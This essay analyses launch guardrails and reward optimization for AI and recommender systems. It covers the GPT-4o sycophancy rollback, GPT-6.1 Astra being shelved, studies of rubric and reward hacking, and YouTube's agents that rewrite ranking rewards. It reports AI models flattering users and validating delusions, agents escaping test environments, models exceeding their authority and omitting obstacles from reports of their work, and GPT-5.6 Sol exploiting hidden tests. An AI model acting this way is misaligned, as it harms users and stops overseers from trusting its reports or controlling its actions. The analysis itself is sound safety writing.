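| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No failure reported |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought it "slightly off" |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

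Of these, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well on those ratings in the test. The other two measures had a similar weakness, since people may prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison and may use a flattering chatbot more. As with the Bing bug, one fault could raise every metric in the set.

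An A/B test can also miss severe but rare harm. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, a test on 50,000 people will more likely than not include none of those harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean serious harm to about 5,000 people.

The flattery wasn't rare, though, and a test for it would probably have found it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned this work into a guardrail evaluation that a new model had to undergo before launch.

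The remaining check came from expert testers, who know the Model Spec well and spend time with a model to judge whether its behaviour seems right. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks". The testers had a few subjective misgivings, and the company had to decide whether to withhold the update because of them. It launched the update because the users in the test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

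The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

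### What the New York Times reported

Seven months later, a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gave a less flattering account of the decision. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a candidate labelled "HH" internally became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned more often. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

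The two accounts differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to the Times, the team correctly identified the fault before launch. People can remember a warning as clearer than it was once they know the outcome, and a company has an interest in describing a warning it ignored as vague. In both accounts, staff had doubts, and users' response outweighed them.

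The Times also reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key success metrics under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Bing relies on a similar measure, but searchers can usually tell whether they found what they wanted. A chatbot user who is flattered may come back satisfied without learning that the advice was bad, so their satisfaction does not reliably show whether the product helped.

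The trouble began before the April update. The Decoder notes that by March, Altman was receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, and in some of these conversations the chatbot had validated delusions. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. This count doesn't show how common the crises were or how far the chatbot caused them, but the March emails suggest that the version OpenAI restored had some of the same fault. A guardrail that only checks whether an update is worse than the current model would have accepted an equally sycophantic new version.

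### Making behaviour a reason to block

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. Most importantly, it promised to treat behavioural issues, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good.

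This turns expert judgement into a guardrail with a veto, at least on paper. However, the promise doesn't specify how many testers must object, how serious their objection must be, or who decides when they disagree with the metrics. Those details matter because in April the company overruled some testers who had objected.

In its first post-mortem, OpenAI proposed a different remedy, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help if people who receive flattery eventually feel misled, as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads. But a person who comes to rely on a chatbot's approval may stay satisfied for months, and the harm would then appear as a success in a longer test.

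OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model in August 2025, reported a direct measure of sycophancy, which avoids that problem. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

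These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If training and evaluation use the same kind of grader, the model's score can improve partly because the model learns to flatter in ways the grader doesn't recognize. The figures from real traffic are some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar conversations, but weaker evidence against flattery that the grader misses in both tests and real traffic.

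Sycophancy has since become less prominent in OpenAI's publications. The alignment chapter of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and communication between agents, but none on sycophancy. Elsewhere, the card reports that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance among users under 18, a related problem. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally, but the alignment chapter gives no score that outsiders can compare with those from 2025.

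### The model OpenAI held back

By 2026, OpenAI was most worried about failures by agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. That July, some of its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then introduced alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model, according to the same system card.

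In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right, because the tests put the model in different situations. So whether a model passes a guardrail on "staying within its authority" depends on which situations the company decides to test.

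On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what work it had done. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

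The model did improve on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This gain and the fault may have the same cause. Suppose an agent has to update a report but lacks access to a folder it needs. It looks lazy if it stops, but if it finds another way into the folder, it completes the task by exceeding its authority. Training that rewards finished work discourages stopping and can encourage such workarounds, unless something else in the reward favours asking for permission. A composite score could have let the extra persistence offset the loss of control, but OpenAI treated the loss as a reason not to launch.

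Jain gave the main reasons on the record. Other details, including the model's use of external tools when this could be unsafe, come from the Wall Street Journal's report on the internal tests. None of the accounts gives a score, a threshold or the number of tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing, but not whether the model missed a numerical limit or people judged it unfit.

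The 2025 promise probably doesn't fully explain the decision. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with agents that broke out of their test environments, and that same month it had paused tool use by its most capable models after another incident, which it said involved a different model. These incidents gave OpenAI strong reasons to hold back an agent that exceeded its authority, whatever its launch rules were.

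The guardrail that OpenAI built for each fault would also have missed the other. An agent can exceed its authority without being sycophantic, so a sycophancy score would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests of whether an agent respects access restrictions would have revealed little wrong with the GPT-4o update.

### The version that followed

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, nearly two months after holding back the model's predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation called "Blocker Deception". The card's overall finding, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

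One of OpenAI's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a similar problem with how the model reported its work to users. OpenAI therefore seems to tolerate some decline in this area. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than 6.1 on this point, and the decline from GPT-6 may be small. Without scores for 6.1 or a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether the tolerance was sensible or whether the company widened it to release a model.

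The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated. This weakens any guardrail that relies on staged tests, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test than it does with users. The statistical rules of Airbnb and Spotify don't account for this, because a product change such as a new button on a web page can't detect a test. More test cases would narrow the confidence interval around the model's behaviour in tests, but its behaviour with users might differ.

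### Can expert judgement serve as a guardrail?

Unlike the metrics, the April testers could notice a fault that nobody had defined in advance, such as the wrong tone in a conversation. OpenAI knew of their doubts but still had a reasonable argument for launching, because professional testers often dislike something that turns out to be harmless.

Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault that the metrics miss, and that experts object to 70 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object on average to 3.5 faulty ones and 19 good ones, so only about 16 percent of their objections would be correct. Giving them a veto would still be worthwhile if launching a faulty update does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as delaying a good one. That is quite plausible for a product with 500 million weekly users and a delay of perhaps two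 weeks.

Using more testers reduces the noise. If three experts judged each update independently and the company acted when at least two objected, it would catch 78 percent of the faulty updates and delay only 10 percent of the good ones. Real testers are less independent. OpenAI's work for the same company and have all absorbed the same Model Spec, so they are likely to share some blind spots. They should at least record their views before they see the A/B results, because a popular model is harder to criticize.

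The objection about scale is more serious. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before the rollback, and at the error rates above, its experts would have objected to about one of them. A company can investigate one objection thoroughly. With 1,000 candidates a year, there would be 225 objections, about 190 of them mistaken, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

Experts can save effort by helping build the missing metric instead of scoring every candidate. When a tester reports that a model feels wrong, colleagues can read the model's conversations, identify the fault and write an automated evaluation for it, which then runs on every later candidate with little effort. OpenAI did this for sycophancy only after the launch. If it had spent a week in April investigating the testers' doubts, it might have had the evaluation in time. People still have to find each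 new fault, and a grader built from one kind of flattery may miss other kinds.

A company could also limit its experts' workload by showing them only the few candidates that score best, but the metrics would then have already shaped the choice. If flattery raises return visits, the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates are likely to be among the most flattering, and the experts may have nothing better to approve. To find out which qualities raise the scores, the experts would also need to try some low-scoring candidates.

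## What happens to qualities left off the list

The guardrails that OpenAI added after each failure cover faults it had already seen. Any such list is finite, and users care about things that no company has thought to measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) mathematically modeled an optimizer working from an incomplete list. They give the conditions under which enough optimization drives the unlisted qualities to their minimum and leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

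### A shared resource and an incomplete score

The model describes a product's state, s, by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. People value all of them, so the total value V(s) increases with each one. The attributes share a limited resource, such as users' attention or space on the screen. A constraint function C(s) increases with every attribute, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute i also has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall. The optimizer maximizes a score that depends on only J of the L attributes.

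The optimizer can reach the maximum score and stop only when every unlisted attribute is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, and using that resource on a listed attribute would raise the score.

That might be harmless if the floor is high. To prove harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions. Pushing the product far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which can happen when each further increase in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses. At least one unlisted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed score that leaves something out eventually lowers the total value, however carefully people chose the listed attributes.

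Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The score includes only ad revenue and engagement quality. The next table follows these rules but uses an invented starting point and sets every floor at zero.

| Rule | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
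|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Maximize revenue + engagement quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, but diversity must not fall | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 0 | 17.2 |
| The same, but diversity and well-being may each fall by at most 10% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 19.3 |

If diversity and well-being fall together, the total rises from 17.6 to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then drops to 14.1. A company that checked early would see a real improvement. With a guardrail on diversity, the whole loss falls on well-being. Guardrails on both attributes keep the total close to its maximum, but they require a measure of community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider extremely hard to get.

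### Where a company's experiments differ

In the model, losses are unavoidable only once the resource runs out. A product with bugs or slow pages has slack, and fixing those problems can improve every attribute at once. Slack is probably scarcer in a product that engineers have tuned for years.

Optimization can trade away an unlisted quality only if lowering that quality doesn't hurt the score. Bing's sessions-per-user metric made this harder, because bad results eventually drive searchers away. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, return visits depend less closely on good answers.

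The theorem describes an optimizer that runs to the end. People who test a few cautious ideas may stop while the total is still rising. A heavy automated search can continue past the point where it stops rising, so it removes a protection that companies have had without planning it.

The theorem assumes a fixed score, but companies revise their metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can prevent the harm, but only under certain assumptions about the optimizer. If the optimizer may waste resources, for example by destroying diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, no strategy can guarantee a better result than switching it off immediately. If it never sacrifices more than it needs to, people can guarantee an improvement by scoring the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. This guarantee holds only near the current state, so people have to choose a new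 list before the product moves too far. A company that launches changes of the same size 40 times as fast would have to revise its list 40 times as often.

The paper's other remedy is to hold all the unlisted attributes constant, which amounts to a guardrail on each of them. Any gain in the score is then a gain in total value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a system from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

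Even a complete list may not be enough, because a score can include every attribute and still combine them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent whose objective includes all the attributes people care about, and still finds conditions under which the state the agent ranks highest can be catastrophic for people.

### A selection example with exact measurement

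Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the end state of optimization, but a company picks one variant from a finite number. A simple example shows how the expected harm depends on that number. The example assumes exact measurement, so it leaves out the statistical errors and accumulating tolerances that Airbnb and Spotify face.

Each variant has an effect T on the target metric, G on a guarded quality and U on an unmeasured quality. Each effect follows a standard normal distribution across variants, and 0 means no change. T and U have a correlation of −0.3, so variants that do well on the target tend to be slightly worse on the unmeasured quality. T and G are independent. The company launches the variant with the highest T among those with G ≥ 0.

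Without the guardrail, a variant's expected U is −0.3 × T. The highest T among 10 variants averages 1.54, so the winner's expected U is −0.46. Among 1,000 variants, the highest T averages 3.24, so the winner's expected U falls to −0.97.

Suppose the company adds the guardrail, but G is unrelated to U. About half the variants pass. The highest T averages 1.16 among 5 variants and 3.04 among 500, so the expected U is −0.35 or −0.91, respectively. Accounting for variation in the number that pass changes the −0.35 to −0.34. The guardrail does not protect U, because the company would get the same small improvement by discarding half its variants at random.

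If G and U instead have a correlation of 0.6, then

expected U = −0.3 × T + 0.6 × G

The variants that pass have an average G of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Since T and G are independent, choosing the passing variant with the highest T does not change that average. The guardrail therefore adds 0.6 × 0.80 ≈ 0.48 to the expected U, however many variants the company tests.

| Expected U of the winner | 10 variants | 1,000 variants |
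|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | −0.46 | −0.97 |
| Guardrail unrelated to U | −0.35 | −0.91 |
| Guardrail correlated with U at 0.6 | +0.13 | −0.43 |

The related guardrail raises the winner's expected unmeasured quality by a fixed 0.48, while the loss from selecting on T grows with the number of variants tested. The two effects cancel at about 23 variants. Beyond that, the company should expect its winner to harm the unmeasured quality, even though every launch passes the related guardrail.

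The expected loss grows slowly, though. With an unrelated guardrail, testing a hundred times as many variants multiplies it by 2.6. The chance that the winner lowers U at all rises from about 64 to 83 percent.

If the company tightens the guardrail to G ≥ 1, about 159 of 1,000 variants pass, and the related guardrail's credit rises to 0.92. The winner's expected U is then about +0.1, and it stays positive until the search reaches roughly 3,300 variants. The tighter guardrail also lowers the winner's average T, the target metric, from 3.0 to 2.7.

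Suppose the company instead drops the guardrail and picks the variant with the highest composite score, T + G. With the correlation of 0.6 between G and U, the winner's expected U is +0.33 from 10 variants and +0.69 from 1,000. A bigger search now helps because it also finds variants with higher G, whereas a guardrail doesn't reward G beyond its limit. But this relies on G and U staying related at the extremes. A search that rewards G without limit may find variants that raise G without raising U.

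All of these results depend on the sign of the correlation between T and U. If the correlation is +0.3, the winner's expected U without a guardrail is +0.46 from 10 variants and +0.97 from 1,000. The related guardrail raises these figures to +0.83 and +1.39, and an unrelated one lowers them slightly by shrinking the pool. If the correlation is zero, testing more variants does not change U on average. Because a company's usual metrics don't include U, it has to measure U at least once to learn the sign, perhaps by having people rate a random sample of variants that includes some that scored poorly.

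### Early experiments with several scores

Training a language model optimizes a score much harder than choosing among finished variants does, because training adjusts the model thousands of times in whatever direction raises the score. Researchers can therefore use training to study heavy optimization. The score often comes from a reward model, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. To check whether the answers improve, researchers use another measure that they keep out of training.

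In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues used a composite of two scores to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score compared the wording of the model's line with that of the original line, and the other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, the researchers averaged several other metrics of wording and variety.

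Raising either score alone improved the stand-in up to a turning point, which the researchers call a proxy point, and then made it worse. They also estimated the best levels for the two scores together, which differed from the separate proxy points because the scores were correlated. So a company that sets each metric's limit in isolation may set all of them wrongly.

The researchers then replaced the weighted sum with targets. The model had to bring each score to its turning point and otherwise stay as close as possible to the original GPT-2. Training adjusted the weight on each score according to how far the score was from its target. This worked better than fixed weights and held up better when they trained for three times as long. Targets 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results.

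An ordinary guardrail sets a minimum for some other quality, but this method also limits the success metric itself. A company could copy it by giving no credit for clicks above the level at which they stop predicting satisfaction. But Moskovitz and colleagues used the stand-in for true quality to find the turning points, and they acknowledge that every method they tested needs at least some access to the true measure.

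*Safe RLHF* (2023) compared fixed weights with a constraint more directly. It trained models for both helpfulness and harmlessness, using seven fixed weights on harm from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as a constraint whose weight rose or fell with the measured harm. This favours guardrails over composites, at least when both qualities have a score.

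The constrained form is still in use. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted Moskovitz's method to a single learned reward model, repeating the search for the turning point several times and using the most cautious result. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a widely studied version with one primary objective and a minimum threshold for each of the others, the same structure as a success metric with guardrails.

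### Several judges of the same thing

Another defence uses several reward models at once. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data. In some runs, the researchers made 25 percent of those labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

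Suppose the five models give an answer scores of 9, 8, 9, 8 and 2. The average is 7.2, which still looks good. Coste and colleagues also tried two other rules. One uses the lowest score, here 2, and the other subtracts from the average a penalty that grows with the models' disagreement. The lowest-score rule resembles a set of guardrails that can each veto an answer, because a low score from any one model is enough to make the overall score low.

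One test used the rules to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each question. With the noisy labels, selecting by the average eventually made the true score fall. Both cautious rules avoided this and improved the final result by up to about 75 percent over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

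These are strong results against accidental errors, which differ from one reward model to the next, but they don't show that an ensemble protects an unlisted quality. If the labels leave something out, all five models will tend to leave it out and agree with one another. The experiment could not test this, because the large model that defined true quality also supplied the labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which introduced this kind of experiment, acknowledges that people may label an answer as better when it only appears to be what they wanted, and that the set-up cannot detect this.

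### Checklists as rewards

More recent work uses rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. An AI judge marks each criterion, and training usually uses the weighted sum of the marks as the reward. A rubric resembles a company's metric set much more than a single reward model does, because people can see what it includes and leaves out.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. They used a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others, then had three leading AI models regrade the answers. This let them separate mistakes in applying the rubric from faults in the rubric itself.

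With the weak judge, many of the apparent gains were marking errors. Among medical criteria that this judge marked as newly satisfied, the share that all three re-markers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, with no upward trend.

Better judging did not solve the problem of qualities missing from the rubric. The three re-markers preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they compared the answers without it. They also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale.

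| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90 percent of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9 percent to checking that statements were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good answer includes is easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. Training raised the share of criteria for required content that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share they met of the criteria for accuracy and unwanted material fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

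Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They trained only once per configuration, and their final judges were AI models that may share blind spots. But the same judges reversed their preference when judging without the rubric, which is hard to explain unless the rubric omitted qualities that affected their judgments.

### Adding up criteria or requiring them together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from this reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of points earned on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. An AI model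 applied both sets of criteria.

As in any weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an important one, so an answer that omits an urgent referral can regain the points with a reminder to drink water. The researchers instead group related criteria and multiply their marks, which are 1 or 0, so a single failure gives the whole group zero. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points.

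These are the results for the smaller model, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A team that looked only at coverage would report success for a model whose appropriateness had fallen by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The ProRubric model wrote about half as much and met both.

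The researchers could see part of the problem before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Under the sum, merely naming a checklist item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A company could test its composite the same way, by making deliberately bad edits to its product offline and checking whether the score falls.

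Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since answers that were 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate. Changing the weights didn't help either. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing them causes part of the harm.

Most of the loss remained, however. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reward still adding the groups together. But when they put every criterion into one group, so that points from other groups couldn't compensate for a failure, appropriateness still reached only 36.9. The omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe probably explain much of the remaining gap, because requiring every listed quality doesn't protect the qualities left off the list.

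Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness in three of the four areas compared, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 points in writing. In the terms of the selection example, T and U seem to be positively related in writing, though the researchers don't know why.

*RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in a rubric before training starts. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which removes random criteria at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot add a criterion that the rubric left out.

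### Gaps found by chance and gaps found on purpose

In the selection example, nobody is trying to lower U. The proposer generates variants without regard to how the company scores them, and some happen to improve the target, T, while lowering U, which the company doesn't measure. The expected harm depends on the number of variants and how T and U are related among them. Training also makes whatever earned a high score more likely to recur, but a model can learn to write long answers this way without planning to defeat the rubric.

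An agent can also exploit a scorer by using information about the scoring to choose actions that raise the score without doing the task. METR (2026), which independently tests AI models, reported a clear case in June 2026 in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one software task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

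The exploits left METR without an overall measurement it considers robust. METR estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. The estimate was about 11 hours when detected cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

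This was a software test, so it doesn't show how often an agent would cheat in a product experiment. Real users are harder to manipulate than a test file. But an agent that can edit the product's code may be able to change how the software counts a visit, or find out which users a guardrail metric tracks.

The numbers in the selection example change if the agent deliberately exploits the scorer, because it no longer draws variants from a fixed pool. Suppose it looks for changes that raise T at the expense of whatever the company doesn't check, and this strengthens the negative correlation between T and U from −0.3 to −0.8. With an unrelated guardrail, the winner of 10 variants then has an expected U of −0.93, about the same as the winner of 1,000 variants proposed without regard to the scorer. The agent may also learn to satisfy G in ways that do nothing for U, which would remove the benefit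 of a related guardrail.

Limiting the number of variants is a reasonable defence against accidental gaps but a weak one against deliberate exploitation. To guard against exploitation, a company has to keep the agent away from the scoring code and logs, inspect how each winner got its score, and reject exploits even when every metric improves. Hiding the list of metrics offers limited protection, because an agent that submits two variants differing only in accuracy and gets the same offline score for both can infer that accuracy doesn't count.

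## YouTube: agents that rewrite the ranking model and its reward

Google lets AI agents propose changes to the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page, where people play a video. The agents may change how the model learns, its structure, or its reward, the formula that determines which outcomes training encourages. They don't choose the business metrics that Google uses to judge the finished model in an A/B test. A rule that keeps agents away from the scoring code therefore has to specify which of these scores it covers.

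### Two agents and a shared journal

Formally, the system searches for a configuration x that will

maximize M(x), subject to cost_j(x) ≤ limit_j for every j

M stands for the main business metrics, such as watch time, and the costs are system-level ones, such as the computing needed for training. A change could satisfy all these limits and still lead the model to recommend worse videos.

M takes a long time to measure, so Google divides the work between two loops, which *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company NetEase, describes as a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, an offline agent built on Google's Gemini language models proposes changes and screens them without involving users. It works under one of three personas, or sets of instructions, covering the optimizer (the method that adjusts the model during training), the architecture and the reward.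 For the first two, it trains hundreds of candidates and keeps those with the lowest loss, a measure of prediction error.

An online agent runs the slow loop. It takes the best offline candidates and engineers' proposals from a queue, in order of arrival unless an engineer reorders them. It checks that each configuration will run, waits for the trained model, gives it a share of live traffic and collects the results. It then records the results in a journal that the offline agent reads before making its next proposals. If a candidate did well offline but badly with users, the offline agent can avoid similar ideas.

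Google says the system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 when engineers do the work. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

Google's engineers also tested which parts of the offline agent mattered, using six runs of 70 ideas for each version. A larger Gemini model found better optimizer settings than a smaller one, and the agent did best when it saw the full history sorted by loss. These tests measured only offline loss, so they don't show whether such improvements to the agent give people better recommendations.

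Without guidance, the agent proposed very small changes, such as trying a learning rate of 0.1 and then 0.11. Google therefore tells it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. This is a sensible way to look for large gains, but it also pushes the search towards unfamiliar changes, whose effects are hard to predict from past experiments.

### Why a new reward needs a different check

Suppose the ranking model is comparing two videos for a viewer. For video A, it predicts 10 minutes of watch time and a 10 percent chance of active engagement, such as a comment. For video B, it predicts 8 minutes and a 40 percent chance. A ranks higher if the reward is minutes watched, but B ranks higher, by 12 to 11, if the reward is minutes watched plus 10 times the chance of engagement.

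A better architecture would estimate those four numbers more accurately, while a new reward changes which video should rank first even when the estimates are perfect.

It also makes the usual offline comparison meaningless. A model that predicts clicks will normally have a lower loss than one that predicts clicks followed by satisfaction, because the second task is harder. An agent that chose rewards by their loss would come to favour whatever is easiest to predict. Google therefore has the reward persona query the training logs to see whether a proposed reward rises with behaviour the company considers desirable, such as spending a long time on a video.

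This is a weaker test than a fixed measure. The logs record what people did when their videos were ranked using the old reward, and a new reward will change what they see. Long viewing might go with enjoyment in the logs, but a model trained to increase viewing time may favor videos that people keep watching without enjoying.

### One reward change, from idea to launch

Google describes one reward change that reached users. The agent searched the logs for signals related to engagement and combined three of them into a new reward. One indicates whether a person is actively engaging with content on the site, another measures their affinity for the channel, and the third relates to video quality.

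In the process Google describes, the agent writes such an idea as an edit to the current configuration, and another persona reviews the code and corrects errors. The online agent then trains a model on the new reward and tests it on live traffic. Google published the results of this launch and five others. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 95 percent level.

| Change | Metric for all of YouTube | Metric for the part of YouTube tested |
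|---|---|---|
| New optimizer | +0.06%* | +0.12%* |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% | +0.06% |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% | +0.09%* |
| New gates in the architecture | +0.06%* | +0.14%* |
| Refined gates | −0.02% | +0.12%* |
| New reward | +0.03%* | +0.13%* |

The second column shows why a company shouldn't judge a team only by metrics for its own part of the product. The refined gates clearly raised the local metric, but YouTube as a whole showed no gain. The local increase may have been too small to detect in the total, or people may have moved from one part of YouTube to another.

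Google says the two speed improvements did not hurt business metrics. The table shows no statistically significant loss, which is a lower standard than Spotify's non-inferiority test.

Google says the new optimizer, architecture and reward all outperformed versions its engineers had designed. This is good evidence that agents can raise these metrics in a mature product. The optimizer may have been easy to improve, though, because engineers had left its settings unchanged to avoid the work of tuning them.

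The results provide much less evidence about user satisfaction, because they show only that business metrics rose. Google's engineers say the new reward links training more closely to long-term satisfaction, and a signal for video quality could well help. But if the new reward led people to watch more videos that they later regretted, watch time would also rise and the launch would still look like a success.

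Google could separate the two explanations by asking people in both groups of the A/B test whether the videos were worth their time, and keeping the answers out of the reward and the launch decision. In the meantime, the fixed business metrics give some protection. A reward that drives people away quickly enough for the live test to detect it should fail there, however well it correlated with engagement in the logs.

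### A guardrail in the prompt

Google published the template for the offline agent's prompt. It lists the online metrics to maximize, in order of importance, and, under the heading "Guardrails", a third metric that the agent must keep at or below +1 percent. The template doesn't name this metric, but higher values are presumably worse, as with a cost, a delay or a count of complaints, because the limit is on an increase.

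One percent is also a wide tolerance here. It is about 17 times the largest YouTube-level gain in the table.

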